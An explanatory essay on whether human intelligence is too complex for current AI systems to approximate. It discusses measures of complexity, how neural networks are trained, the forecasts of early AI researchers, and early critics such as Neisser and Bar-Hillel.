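# Is human intelligence too complex for current AI systems to approximate?

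## What does it mean to say that intelligence is too complex to approximate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what takes intelligence in people, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or planning a journey. Since the field began in the 1950s, some critics have argued that the human mind is too complex for this to succeed. On this view, today's AI systems cannot come close to human intelligence, and the first AI researchers thought machines could only because they did not know how complex it was. Others reply that the critics do not know how complex it is either.

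In the form of premises, the argument runs:

1. Human intelligence has a complexity of at least a certain size.
2. Current AI systems cannot reach that size.
3. A system that does not reach that size cannot approximate human intelligence.
4. Therefore current AI systems cannot approximate human intelligence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "complexity" means the same thing in all of them. Its meaning can easily shift between premises. For example, someone who counts the connections in a brain to show that intelligence is complex, and then counts lines of code to show that AI systems are simple, has used two different measures of complexity.

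The agnostic reply is that nobody knows whether the complexity of human intelligence reaches any such size. An agnostic need not think that the mind is simple or that machines have caught up with it. The claim that intelligence is at least so complex asserts a lower bound. Failure to find a small program that behaves intelligently does not establish that bound, because such a program may exist undiscovered. Finding one would establish an upper bound, aוlimit on how complex intelligence could be. Optimists who say that intelligence rests on a few simple principles are asserting an upper bound, so they need evidence too.

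Part of what we don't know is how to measure complexity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) reports that there is no accepted standard for the complexity of a problem, which varies with the person solving it. Psychologists often use simulated "microworlds" instead, in which a person might have to run a shop until it reaches a certain revenue. The lack of a standard only partly supports the agnostic, because a critic can still pick one measure of complexity and defend it.

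The dispute is about what a system can do (intelligence), not whether it experiences anything (consciousness). Saying that intelligence is too complex for current AI systems to approximate also differs from saying that some human thought cannot be computed at all, because something too complex for present machines may still be computable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem in 1961 to argue that some human thought cannot be computed, a claim that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) rejects.

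### What "complex" can mean

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warns in *Complexity and Intelligence* that the word "complexity" calls up "a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears inside", an image impressive enough to be mistaken for an explanation. The word can refer to at least four separate properties: how much structure there is to describe, how much computation a process takes to run, how many distinct mechanisms it has, and whether it is a "complex system" in a technical sense.

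Mathematicians measure the amount of structure in an object exactly by its description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a row of 10,000 ones, which has a tiny description length because a program need only print the digit 1 ten thousand times. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has a description length of about 10,000 bits. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

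The choice of programming language changes an object's measured complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant does not grow with the object. But because of it, as Grünwald and Vitányi point out, stating that an object has a complexity of so many bits is not very informative on its own. A critic who puts a number on the complexity of intelligence therefore has to leave a wide margin.

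Something can look complex and still have a short description. The decimal digits of pi have no visible pattern, and a million truly random digits would take about 3.3 million bits to store. Yet in *Unbounded Spigot Algorithms for the Digits of Pi*, Gibbons reprints a two-line program of fewer than 150 characters that prints the first 15,000 digits, then develops programs that keep producing digits without a preset limit. A programmer can make one of these stop after a million digits by adding little more than the number 1,000,000, which takes about 20 bits.

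Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* notes that the Mandelbrot set, like pi, comes from a very simple rule, even though the figure shows new detail however far one zooms in. The page adds that a piece of such an object can have a longer description than the whole, because a program must also specify which piece to produce. Similarly, one particular adult mind might take far more bits to describe than a process that gives rise to minds. This possibility matters for arguments based on the information in the genome.

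None of this shows that intelligence resembles pi. A million coin tosses, written as digits, would look much like the digits of pi but would have no short description. Someone who had never heard of pi would have trouble telling the two apart from the digits alone, and there is no general method for finding out whether a string of digits has a short description. A long description isn't a sign of intelligence either, since random noise has the longest description of all. Grünwald and Vitányi describe a way to divide an object's description into a structural part and a random part. For a mind, only the structure that intelligence depends on would count towards the critic's first premise, not accidental differences between people.

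The amount of computation a task takes is separate from the length of its description. A program for perfect chess can be very short. It only has to follow every legal line of play to its end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result, but no computer could finish doing this. A telephone directory has a long description but takes almost no computation to print. So intelligence could have a short description and still need more computing power than anyone has, or have an enormous description and need little.

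Complexity can also mean the number of distinct mechanisms, which neither measure tracks. In this sense, a mechanical watch is more complex than a memory chip. The watch has perhaps two hundred parts that do many different jobs, while the chip has billions of parts, nearly all of them copies of one cell. People who think of the mind as a large collection of special-purpose devices, such as one for recognising faces and another for grammar, are claiming that it is complex in this sense.

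In the technical sense, a "complex system" has many interacting parts, is open to its environment, and follows rules of behaviour that change as it develops. A conversation is an example. Each remark changes the context and the speakers' aims, and so changes what would count as a sensible next remark. A watch has many parts but is merely complicated, because an engineer can write down equations for it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, complain that writers on AI often confuse complicated systems with complex ones, and they base their case against human-level AI on complex systems in this narrower sense.

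They argue that computers run mathematical models and that nobody can construct an adequate model of a human being in a natural and social environment, so faster hardware will not help. Their argument does not depend on a threshold of size. They do not claim that any part of the mind is non-physical, or that its workings would be uncomputable if someone had the right equations and starting conditions.

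Here an agnostic cannot point to an unknown number, and has to ask instead how anyone could know that a system will never yield a good enough model. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, traced early confidence in AI partly to the belief that intelligent activities differ only in their degree of complexity. A critic who argues from size can share that belief with the optimists and say that the degree is too high. Dreyfus did not accept it, and neither do Landgrebe and Smith.

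### What current AI systems are

The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections that each carry an adjustable number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers write a learning algorithm rather than the rules the network follows. The algorithm runs the network on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Most systems use a design called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention helps the network pick out the most relevant parts of its input. A long first stage of training on text, images and other data gives the network broad knowledge. Developers then train it on selected examples and reward the answers they want. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as a chat window and web access, to make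 a product like ChatGPT.

The learning algorithm is short. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits one into 200 lines of code, along with the network and the instructions for using it after training. The program reads about 32,000 first names and learns to predict each letter from the letters before it. At each step it measures how wrong its predictions were, calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the error, and adjusts all 4,192 weights to reduce it. After 1,000 steps, or about a minute on a laptop, it can produce plausible new names such as "kamon" and "liole". Commercial systems add a great deal of engineering, but Karpathy says none of it changes the core algorithm.

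In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. That is more than 600 million times as many as in Karpathy's program.

So there are two very different answers to how complex an AI system is, and the premise that current systems are too small depends on which one a critic has in mind. A person who had the algorithm, the training data and a record of every random choice could in principle repeat the training and get the same weights. The description lengths therefore obey an inequality:

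K(weights) ≤ K(algorithm) + K(data) + K(random choices) + a constant

A short algorithm can produce a complex trained network, because the data can add as much complexity as they contain. The size of the weight file gives another upper bound on the network's description length, about 2.8 trillion bytes for Kimi K3 at one byte per weight. The true length could be well below either bound, since the weights may contain a lot of repetition or noise.

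The computer scientist Richard Sutton used this distinction between a learning method and what it learns to draw a different conclusion from the critics' premise. In *The Bitter Lesson* he calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and concludes that researchers should stop trying to build those contents in by hand and build only the methods that can discover them. One can thus agree that a mind holds an immense amount and still deny that this puts it beyond a machine with a short learning algorithm. Sutton's distinction does not settle whether learning in fact captures what matters.

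### What "approximate" can mean

An approximation can be much simpler than the thing itself. The fraction 355/113, for example, agrees with pi to six decimal places, which is accurate enough for many practical uses. Whether intelligence is too complex to approximate therefore depends on the size of the smallest system that comes close enough to it, which may be far smaller than an exact copy. A system can come close in performance, behaviour or mechanism. A performance match means that a machine does a task as well as people do, by whatever means. A behaviour match means that it responds as people do, including their errors and habits. A mechanism match is stricter, because the machine must produce its behaviour by processes like those in the human mind or brain.

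Rubik's cube separates them neatly. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, reports that computers have found the shortest solution from every starting position, never more than 20 moves. These solutions have little pattern to them, so the machine looks them up in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred sequences and work through subgoals, such as completing one side, and their whole method fits in a short booklet. (The table is less complex than it looks, too. A short program could rebuild it by searching through all the positions, at an enormous cost in computation.)

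The machine more than matches human performance, but its moves and method are unlike a person's. If the argument from complexity means that a machine must be as complex as a human solver to solve the cube equally well, it is false, because looking up an answer takes none of the solver's eyesight, memory or training. To pass for a human solver, a machine would need to use the booklet's method and produce realistic slips and pauses, and it is hard to say how much complexity that would add. If the machine must match the human mechanism, the argument's premise is close to true by definition, because a system too small to contain the essential parts of a process cannot work by that process.

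Griffiths expects such gaps to be common. People have one lifetime to learn, one brain to think with, and no way to copy its contents into another. He argues that much of what seems typical of human intelligence is an adaptation to those limits. Machines can train on the equivalent of many lifetimes and copy what they learn to other machines. Go experts have found some good moves by AI systems alien because they could see no subgoal behind them. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling et al., 2021) likewise treats human intelligence as one of many possible kinds, and questions whether AI should take it as the standard.

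A critic could fairly object that the cube is a closed puzzle with fixed rules, and that a trick that works there may not carry over to raising a child or running a company. Perhaps only something like the human mechanism can perform well across the full range of what people do. If so, matching human performance across that range would require matching the mechanism, and the argument from complexity would apply to both. But that is a substantial claim about how intelligence works, and the complexity of the human mind does not establish it.

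Whether AI approximates human intelligence also depends on which humans it is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in upbringing, education and the tools they use. For example, a chess program that plays as well as the median adult has no real chance against a grandmaster. The difficulty is real but manageable if a comparison specifies the task and the group of people.

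## What did the first AI researchers expect, and what did they have to go on?

### Forecasts from Turing to Minsky

Five years before anyone used the term "artificial intelligence", the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and has to say which is the human. Turing (1950) forecast that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ bits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

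Estimates of the brain's capacity at the time ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the low end and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small part of that capacity, while most of the rest probably stored visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ bits (about 125 megabytes), "at any rate against a blind man". By his count the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held twice that, and the Manchester computer he was using held about 165,000 bits. Since a program has to fit in the machine's store, his estimate amounts to an upper bound on the description length of something that can talk like a person for five minutes. He admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and defended conjecture as a guide to research.

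Turing also estimated that sixty people could fill such a store in fifty years, at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, if none of their work had to be discarded. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. This relied on a second guess about complexity, which nobody in 1950 could check: he hoped that a child's brain had so little built-in mechanism that it would be easy to program.

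Artificial intelligence got its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, in which McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College working from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They hoped for a significant advance on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language or form concepts, which was ambitious for a summer but well short of building a thinking machine. They allowed that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the greater obstacle was their own inability to write programs that made full use of those computers. They listed a theory of how complex a calculation is among the problems still to be solved,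 so they did not yet have a good way to measure complexity, and they offered no figure for the complexity of the mind.

The boldest early forecasts came from Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and his collaborator Allen Newell. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a talk that Simon had given to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. It predicted that within ten years:

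- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

Simon added that in a "visible future", which he did not date, machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints his evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, and another could find proofs of theorems in logic. Others designed small electric motors, played a fair game of checkers and composed counterpoint. He warned that successful programs of this kind were still very few.

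In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed this and other old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in face-to-face services and in work that required handling rough surroundings flexibly, such as operating earth-moving equipment (Muehlhauser 2016). So Simon had some idea which jobs would be difficult for machines, though he still predicted that machines would be capable of doing them.

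Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that he predicted a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found good reason to doubt the article, which exaggerated what the robot it described could do and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

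### Why the mind looked like a program

Part of the confidence came from mathematics. Turing had shown that one digital computer, given enough storage and time, can imitate any other. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, applied this to the brain in a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes. If the brain is a machine, he reasoned, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. He added that the imitation might run far more slowly than the brain, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do.

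According to one history that Muehlhauser cites, most of the earliest researchers saw their ignorance of how people think as a minor problem that they would overcome in a matter of years. According to another, they believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. If they had been right, building a strong chess program would have taken them most of the way to building a mind.

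Computers also changed how Simon thought about people. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, trace this change to the summer of 1954, when he learned to program an IBM 701 and soon began to think of both humans and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. They argue that the theory came from a new tool rather than from new data. Simon largely agreed when they put this to him, though he replied that he had already been studying decision makers as processors of information. Elsewhere he recalled that, because computers carry out one step at a time, it had seemed natural to assume that people do too. Researchers who assume that minds resemble computers when they build a theory cannot also count that resemblance as evidence for the theory, so the resemblance needed a separate test.

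Simon and Newell wrote the Logic Theorist with the programmer J. C. Shaw. It searched for proofs by trial and error, guided by rules of thumb. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) argued that such a program is a theory of the person who solves the problem. It predicts which problems the person will solve and how long each will take relative to the others, and an experimenter can check these predictions.

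Newell and Simon's next program, the General Problem Solver, allowed a much more detailed comparison with human thinking. It compares the current state of a problem with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up a rule that tends to reduce differences of that kind. If the rule can't be applied yet, the program sets a new goal of making it applicable. It prints this chain of goals as it runs. Newell and Simon asked students to think aloud while solving the same problems, then compared the transcripts with the printout.

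In an example they published in 1961, an engineering student had to turn the first of these expressions into the second, using a list of permitted rules:

(R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q)

~(~Q · P)

A logician reads ⊃ as "if … then", ~ as "not" and · as "and", but the student had only to treat them as marks to rearrange. The comparison ran roughly like this:

1. The first expression contains R and the goal does not, so the program set out to remove R. One rule allows it to keep either half of an "and" expression and drop the other. It kept the left half, found Q missing and gave up, then kept the right half and found P missing. The student thought of the same rule and rejected it without trying it, saying that it would lose either the Q or the P.
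2. The program turned to a rule that can gather the two Rs together. This rule needs the sign ∨ ("or") where the expression has ⊃. A further rule turns A ⊃ B into ~A ∨ B, so the program applied that to the left half and then to the right, which gave (~R ∨ ~P) · (R ∨ Q). The student also wanted to get rid of the ⊃ signs, and proposed the same change to both halves for the same purpose.
3. The gathering rule still did not fit, because the left half now had ~R and the right half had R. The student said that he should have changed only the left half. The program reversed its change to the right half, which restored ~R but brought back the ⊃ and blocked the rule again. The student ran into the same obstacle.

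The program and the student pursued nearly the same goals in nearly the same order, and even got stuck in the same place. This detailed behaviour match is much better evidence of a likeness than the fact that both can solve logic problems, and it gives some support to a mechanism match. It also shows that a short list of simple operations is enough to produce a stretch of reasoning that looks thoughtful from outside, so the program's complexity is an upper bound on what that stretch requires.

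The comparison could not show that the rest of the mind works this way. The programmers had written the table that links differences to rules, and the experimenters had already put the problem into symbols. The student rejected a bad step by looking ahead, while the program had to carry it out first, so the processes differed even here. A different program might also have fitted the transcript as well or better. Yet Newell and colleagues expected the programs that one person uses in different situations to resemble each other in important ways. The hope of getting from logic puzzles to general intelligence depended on that expectation, and a close match on one puzzle did little to support it.

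### What nobody knew

To do the puzzle, the student had to see the blackboard, tell symbols apart and follow spoken instructions. None of this appears in the transcript, because people cannot report how they do it, and the program did none of it. These abilities turned out to be much harder to program than logic. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the standard statement of this point, now known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) quotes him as saying that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility.

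Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and much of what they needed to do so is built into the sensory and motor parts of the brain. Deliberate reasoning is a recent addition that depends on these older parts. Because they work without our noticing, we misjudge which abilities are hard to reproduce. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Minsky's similar remark that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". She also quotes Simon's view that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise your mother. An estimate based on that view would leave out the work of recognising people.

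Common sense caused similar trouble. In the 1980s companies built "expert systems" from rules that specialists had written down. These systems often failed in unfamiliar situations. Mitchell explains that the specialists also relied on background knowledge without realizing it, so they had never put it into the rules.

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed something close to Moravec's ordering a quarter of a century earlier. In 1962 he wrote that the main problem was probably to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that matching a human baby would then cost many times as much, and matching the baby Newton only a small percentage more. But he underestimated how long this would take. According to Muehlhauser, Good guessed in 1962 that machines would get through all these stages and start an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. By 1970 he had moved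 the arrival of a machine far cleverer than any person to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Researchers knew little about the brain, and some acknowledged this. Shannon wrote in 1963 that it had some ten billion neurons (the current estimate is 86 billion), while the simulated networks of the day had a few thousand at most. He added that even with ten billion parts, nobody would know how to connect them. In 1961 he had said that researchers did not understand the brain's circuitry in detail, "or even the operation of the individual components".

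The critics are therefore right that the researchers were ignorant, but this explains less than they suppose, because ignorance left room for both hope and doubt. Shannon knew no more about the brain than Minsky did, yet he concluded in 1963 that machines cleverer than people were a long way off, if they ever came. But Mitchell quotes him in 1961 as confidently expecting something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years.

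### Mitchell's diagnosis

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in 2021 that AI has swung between over-confidence and disappointment partly because of limited understanding of "the nature and complexity of intelligence." She described four fallacies that feed the over-confidence, and her arguments about some of them have held up better than others.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that success at one task is a first step towards doing everything. Mitchell's examples include the chess computer Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue led to nothing very general, but GPT-3 now looks like a real step, since its successors can do many things that nobody built them for. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports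 that one of these successors, a general-purpose model, could study recorded demonstrations and then control simulated robots at least as well as the best published methods on most of twelve benchmarks. Mitchell's warning still holds logically, because nobody could have told from the early successes alone which of the two systems would lead to more general ones.

The mistake behind Moravec's paradox is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The evidence on this point has changed most. Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the things that are easy for people and hardest for machines, but language models now do it fluently. Physical skill has improved more slowly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described robots that could follow a command such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, but still coped badly with odd-shaped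 objects and unexpected events. By October GPT-6-Astra was close to a perfect score on some simulated tasks when it had up to ten times the usual number of steps. On real robots it was good at picking things up from a table but much less reliable with soft materials, precise contact and long jobs. So the paradox has weakened, but much of it remains wherever a machine has to act in the physical world in real time.

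Mitchell uses "wishful mnemonics", a phrase from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, to mean names that assume what a researcher ought to show. McDermott advised anyone who had called part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether it still seemed to understand anything. The name of a test can mislead in the same way, as when a test called "reading comprehension" measures only a limited version of that skill. People can still commit this fallacy as machines improve, because it concerns how they describe the machines.

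The last of the four assumptions is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that human thought also depends on the body, emotions and social life. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) replies that something could be intelligent without any physical intuition, and that a system could in theory gain such intuition without a body, though having one would make this much easier. Turing had argued similarly that a learner can do without some of the usual senses, citing the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. But Keller could touch and move, so her case doesn't show that a mind can do without a body. Mitchell's evidence concerns how human intelligence works, so it bears more on whether AI systems can match its mechanisms than on whether they can match its performance.

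None of this measures how complex intelligence is. If Mitchell is right, people's intuitions about difficulty are unreliable, which should worry anyone who relies on intuition to say that the mind is too complex for machines, as well as the optimists.

### How common was the optimism?

Muehlhauser concluded that AI hype did peak between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate what the famous forecasts implied. The great majority of early AI papers did not mention how soon human-level machines might arrive. Doubters may have had less reason to write about timing, so the published forecasts are a poor sample of opinion.

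The earliest survey he found dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Some of the early enthusiasm may have worn off by then, so the same people might have answered differently in 1960. Still, only five years after Minsky's forecast of "within a generation", a large share of his colleagues expected to wait far longer.

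There were also open doubters from the start. Within months of Simon's talk, the mathematician Richard Bellman responded with *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), which offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions". He also called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what the words meant. In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) answered his charges point by point and wrote that they had meant exactly what those words mean when applied to people.

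In 1961 John McCarthy, the lead author of the Dartmouth proposal, told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computers was "almost completely false". Pierce was not persuaded. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Muehlhauser takes such exchanges as evidence that the leading optimists failed to convince most people. He guesses that a careful outsider who studied the field for a week or so would have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce.

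### How the forecasts turned out

None of Simon's four predictions came true by the end of 1967, when they were due. A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after that deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. Simon had wanted to extract the strategies of expert players and teach them to a machine, but one of Deep Blue's programmers said that it played "through sheer speed of calculation". Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that Simon predicted the win but not how the machine would achieve it. In the terms used here, Deep Blue achieved a performance match without the mechanism match that Simon cared about more.

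The prediction that a computer would prove an important theorem came true in 1996, if the Robbins conjecture counts as important. That year a program called EQP proved the conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s and that some good mathematicians had failed to solve. By a stricter standard, the prediction came true later, but no later than 2026.

Simon's prediction about music has no agreed date of success because his test was the opinion of critics, who have never agreed on a verdict. In 1957 he already had a competent judge's opinion that one computer's music was "aesthetically interesting". In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a Bach-style piece by David Cope's program EMI for real Bach.

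His prediction about psychology has not come true as he worded it, because most psychological theories are still not programs. But the idea of the mind as a processor of information did spread through the field, mostly after psychologists got their own computers in the late 1970s. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think psychologists accepted the idea because they had become familiar with computers.

Turing's forecast came closer. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran his game with 284 participants and a five-minute limit. Interrogators picked out the human only 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 when it was told to act like a shy young person who used internet slang. Without that persona they were right 64 per cent of the time, which is still within Turing's limit of 70 per cent. Turing had expected this by about 2000, some 25 years too early. His limit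 was also lenient. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, missed it by only seven points, with interrogators right 77 per cent of the time. Interrogators also gave style and personality as their reasons far more often than knowledge or reasoning, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cautions that such results cover only brief text chats with strangers.

One of the models that passed, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits, some 6,500 times the storage Turing estimated. The model's pass shows that this much storage is enough, but less might do, so Turing's guess could still be right.

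Simon, Minsky and Good all misjudged how hard the task was, as their missed deadlines show, and critics are right that they made their forecasts without knowing how complex the mind is. But the absence of a computer chess champion by 1967 was not evidence that there would never be one. The length of a delay doesn't measure complexity either, because the years may be spent looking for a short program that nobody has thought of, or waiting for faster hardware, as happened with chess. To show that the mind is too complex for present machines, a critic needs to know something about its complexity that the founders did not, and the founders' mistakes don't provide that knowledge.

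## How did critics and defenders first argue about the size of intelligence?

During the 1960s, several critics tried to say what the founders of AI had overlooked. Some of the arguments that followed were about size. An intelligent program might have to be bigger than anyone could write or run, a problem that bigger and faster machines can help with. Other arguments were that human thought might depend on something no digital computer can do, in which case bigger and faster machines would not help.

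### A continent of unknown width

Burck (1964) reported in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that John Kelly of Bell Labs and Oliver Selfridge of MIT disagreed about almost everything to do with intelligent machines. But in a joint paper they agreed that the most controversial question was whether a machine could ever form concepts and generalise as people do. Some researchers were sure no machine ever would, while others believed they were about to succeed.

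Kelly and Selfridge compared the field to pioneers on the edge of a new continent, who had so far only "tested our axes on twigs". In principle, an axe can fell any tree and a bridge can cross any river, but a trunk several miles thick would take a discouragingly long time to cut, and an Amazon with a thirty-knot current might be impossible to bridge. The continent might even be two light-years across. But the pioneers had not seen "a river of molten lava", which would have shown them at once that their tools were useless.

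The trees and rivers stand for obstacles of size, and the lava for an obstacle of kind. Two researchers with opposed views thus admitted that they did not know how big the task was, and said they had seen nothing that ruled it out. That was weak evidence that no such barrier existed, because researchers who had barely started would not expect to have met one yet. Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, made a similar point in a passage that Dreyfus quotes. Armer wrote that even if there was a level of intelligence that machines could never pass, nobody had evidence that it was close to the level of existing machines. There was also no evidence that it was far away.

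Numerical estimates of the task could be badly wrong. Burck gives the brain about 10 billion neurons with an average of 100 connections each, and reports an estimate that copying it would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a neuron and 1 cent a connection. Those figures actually give a total of about $10.5 billion, less than the United States spent on sending people to the moon. Even if every neuron had 10,000 connections, the highest number Burck mentions, the cost would be about $1 trillion, a millionth of the estimate he reports.

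Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program at IBM, shared Claude Shannon's view that nobody knew enough about the brain's connections to copy it. He also believed that human understanding limited what machines could do, because somebody had to show a computer how to do each thing, and this seemed to take more intelligence than the machine would end up with. Burck applied the idea to a program that could write like Shakespeare. He guessed that the program would be several times as long as Shakespeare's works and that writing it might take more talent than Shakespeare had.

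Samuel's own checkers program is a partial counterexample. He gave it routines for storing past positions and for improving how it evaluated new ones, and the program was soon beating him consistently. He put this down to its memory, accuracy and speed, and pointed out that it used no technique unknown to people. But he only had to understand how a machine could get better at checkers, not how to play that well himself. A programmer's understanding therefore limits the learning method more directly than what the machine can learn.

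Some optimists imagined that an intelligent program would be large. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a creative computer with a very large program, supplied by many programmers working independently over a long period, which the computer could change in the light of experience. They thought its behaviour might grow rich and complex enough to surprise even its makers. They did not say how large the program would have to be.

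### Neisser on growth, feeling and mixed motives

The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in *Science* in 1963 that anyone who expected machines to think as people do had misunderstood human thought. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, quotes the three features that Neisser found missing from every program that anyone had written or planned:

- human thinking is part of a process of growth and development, which it both draws on and adds to;
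- it begins in close association with emotions and never entirely loses the connection;
- almost everything a person does serves several motives at once.

Neisser was describing a difference in kind. Burck reports that Neisser thought no programmer could simply add mixed motives to a problem-solving program as one more rule of thumb. Neisser also doubted that anyone would soon find a way to program human drives.

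One researcher replied that a computer could certainly be made to act as foolishly as any human being, and Burck took the point to be that perhaps nobody would want this. For many tasks that is a good answer, since a machine can match human performance at checkers without getting bored or wanting to impress anyone. But Neisser countered that in business, politics or war, the standards for a good decision are as subtle and as mixed in motive as human thinking itself. A machine that knew nothing of human motives would therefore perform badly by those standards. This shows that the machine needs to know about motives, but not that it needs to have them.

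Simon called Neisser's views "perceptive and informed" and agreed that the programs of the day lacked all three features. He then described how a machine that does only one thing at a time could still serve many motives. It can keep its goals in a queue, and it can treat a goal as a bundle of conditions. Simon's example is a gentleman at dinner who wants to satisfy his hunger with cooked, legally obtained roast beef, and to eat it with a knife and fork while wearing a dinner jacket. The machine can drop a goal once it has done well enough, run out of time or tried all its methods without success.

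Simon added an interruption system to these mechanisms. While the main program runs, a second process monitors for urgent matters, such as a loud noise, hunger or an anxious thought. When it detects one, it sets the current goal aside for a new one. Simon argued that such a mechanism has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion.

If Simon was right, a few mechanisms can account for human behaviour that had seemed different in kind from a program's. He thought existing programs seemed single-minded largely because their programmers had given them such simple criteria for success. Supplying richer criteria might still be an enormous job, so his answer turned part of Neisser's objection into a question of size, but he did not estimate that size. He also left growth and development to another paper and said little about what emotions feel like. He offered a theory of how such a system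 could work, but had not built one that behaved like a person.

### Bar-Hillel and the first-step fallacy

Machine translation was the critics' best example of misplaced confidence. In 1954 researchers produced a mechanical dictionary that converted text into another language piece by piece. Over the next ten years, five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research, but by 1965 this research had not produced good automatic translation.

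The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that early researchers expected a working system soon because they had quickly solved a large number of problems. But those problems were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus mocked this reasoning, called the first-step fallacy, by remarking that the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon.

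Bar-Hillel also tried to show that the goal was out of reach. In his example, a boy called Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. The story ends, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. English readers choose the enclosure at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes and both sorts of pen are. Bar-Hillel declared that no existing or imaginable program could make a computer choose correctly. The computer would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite.

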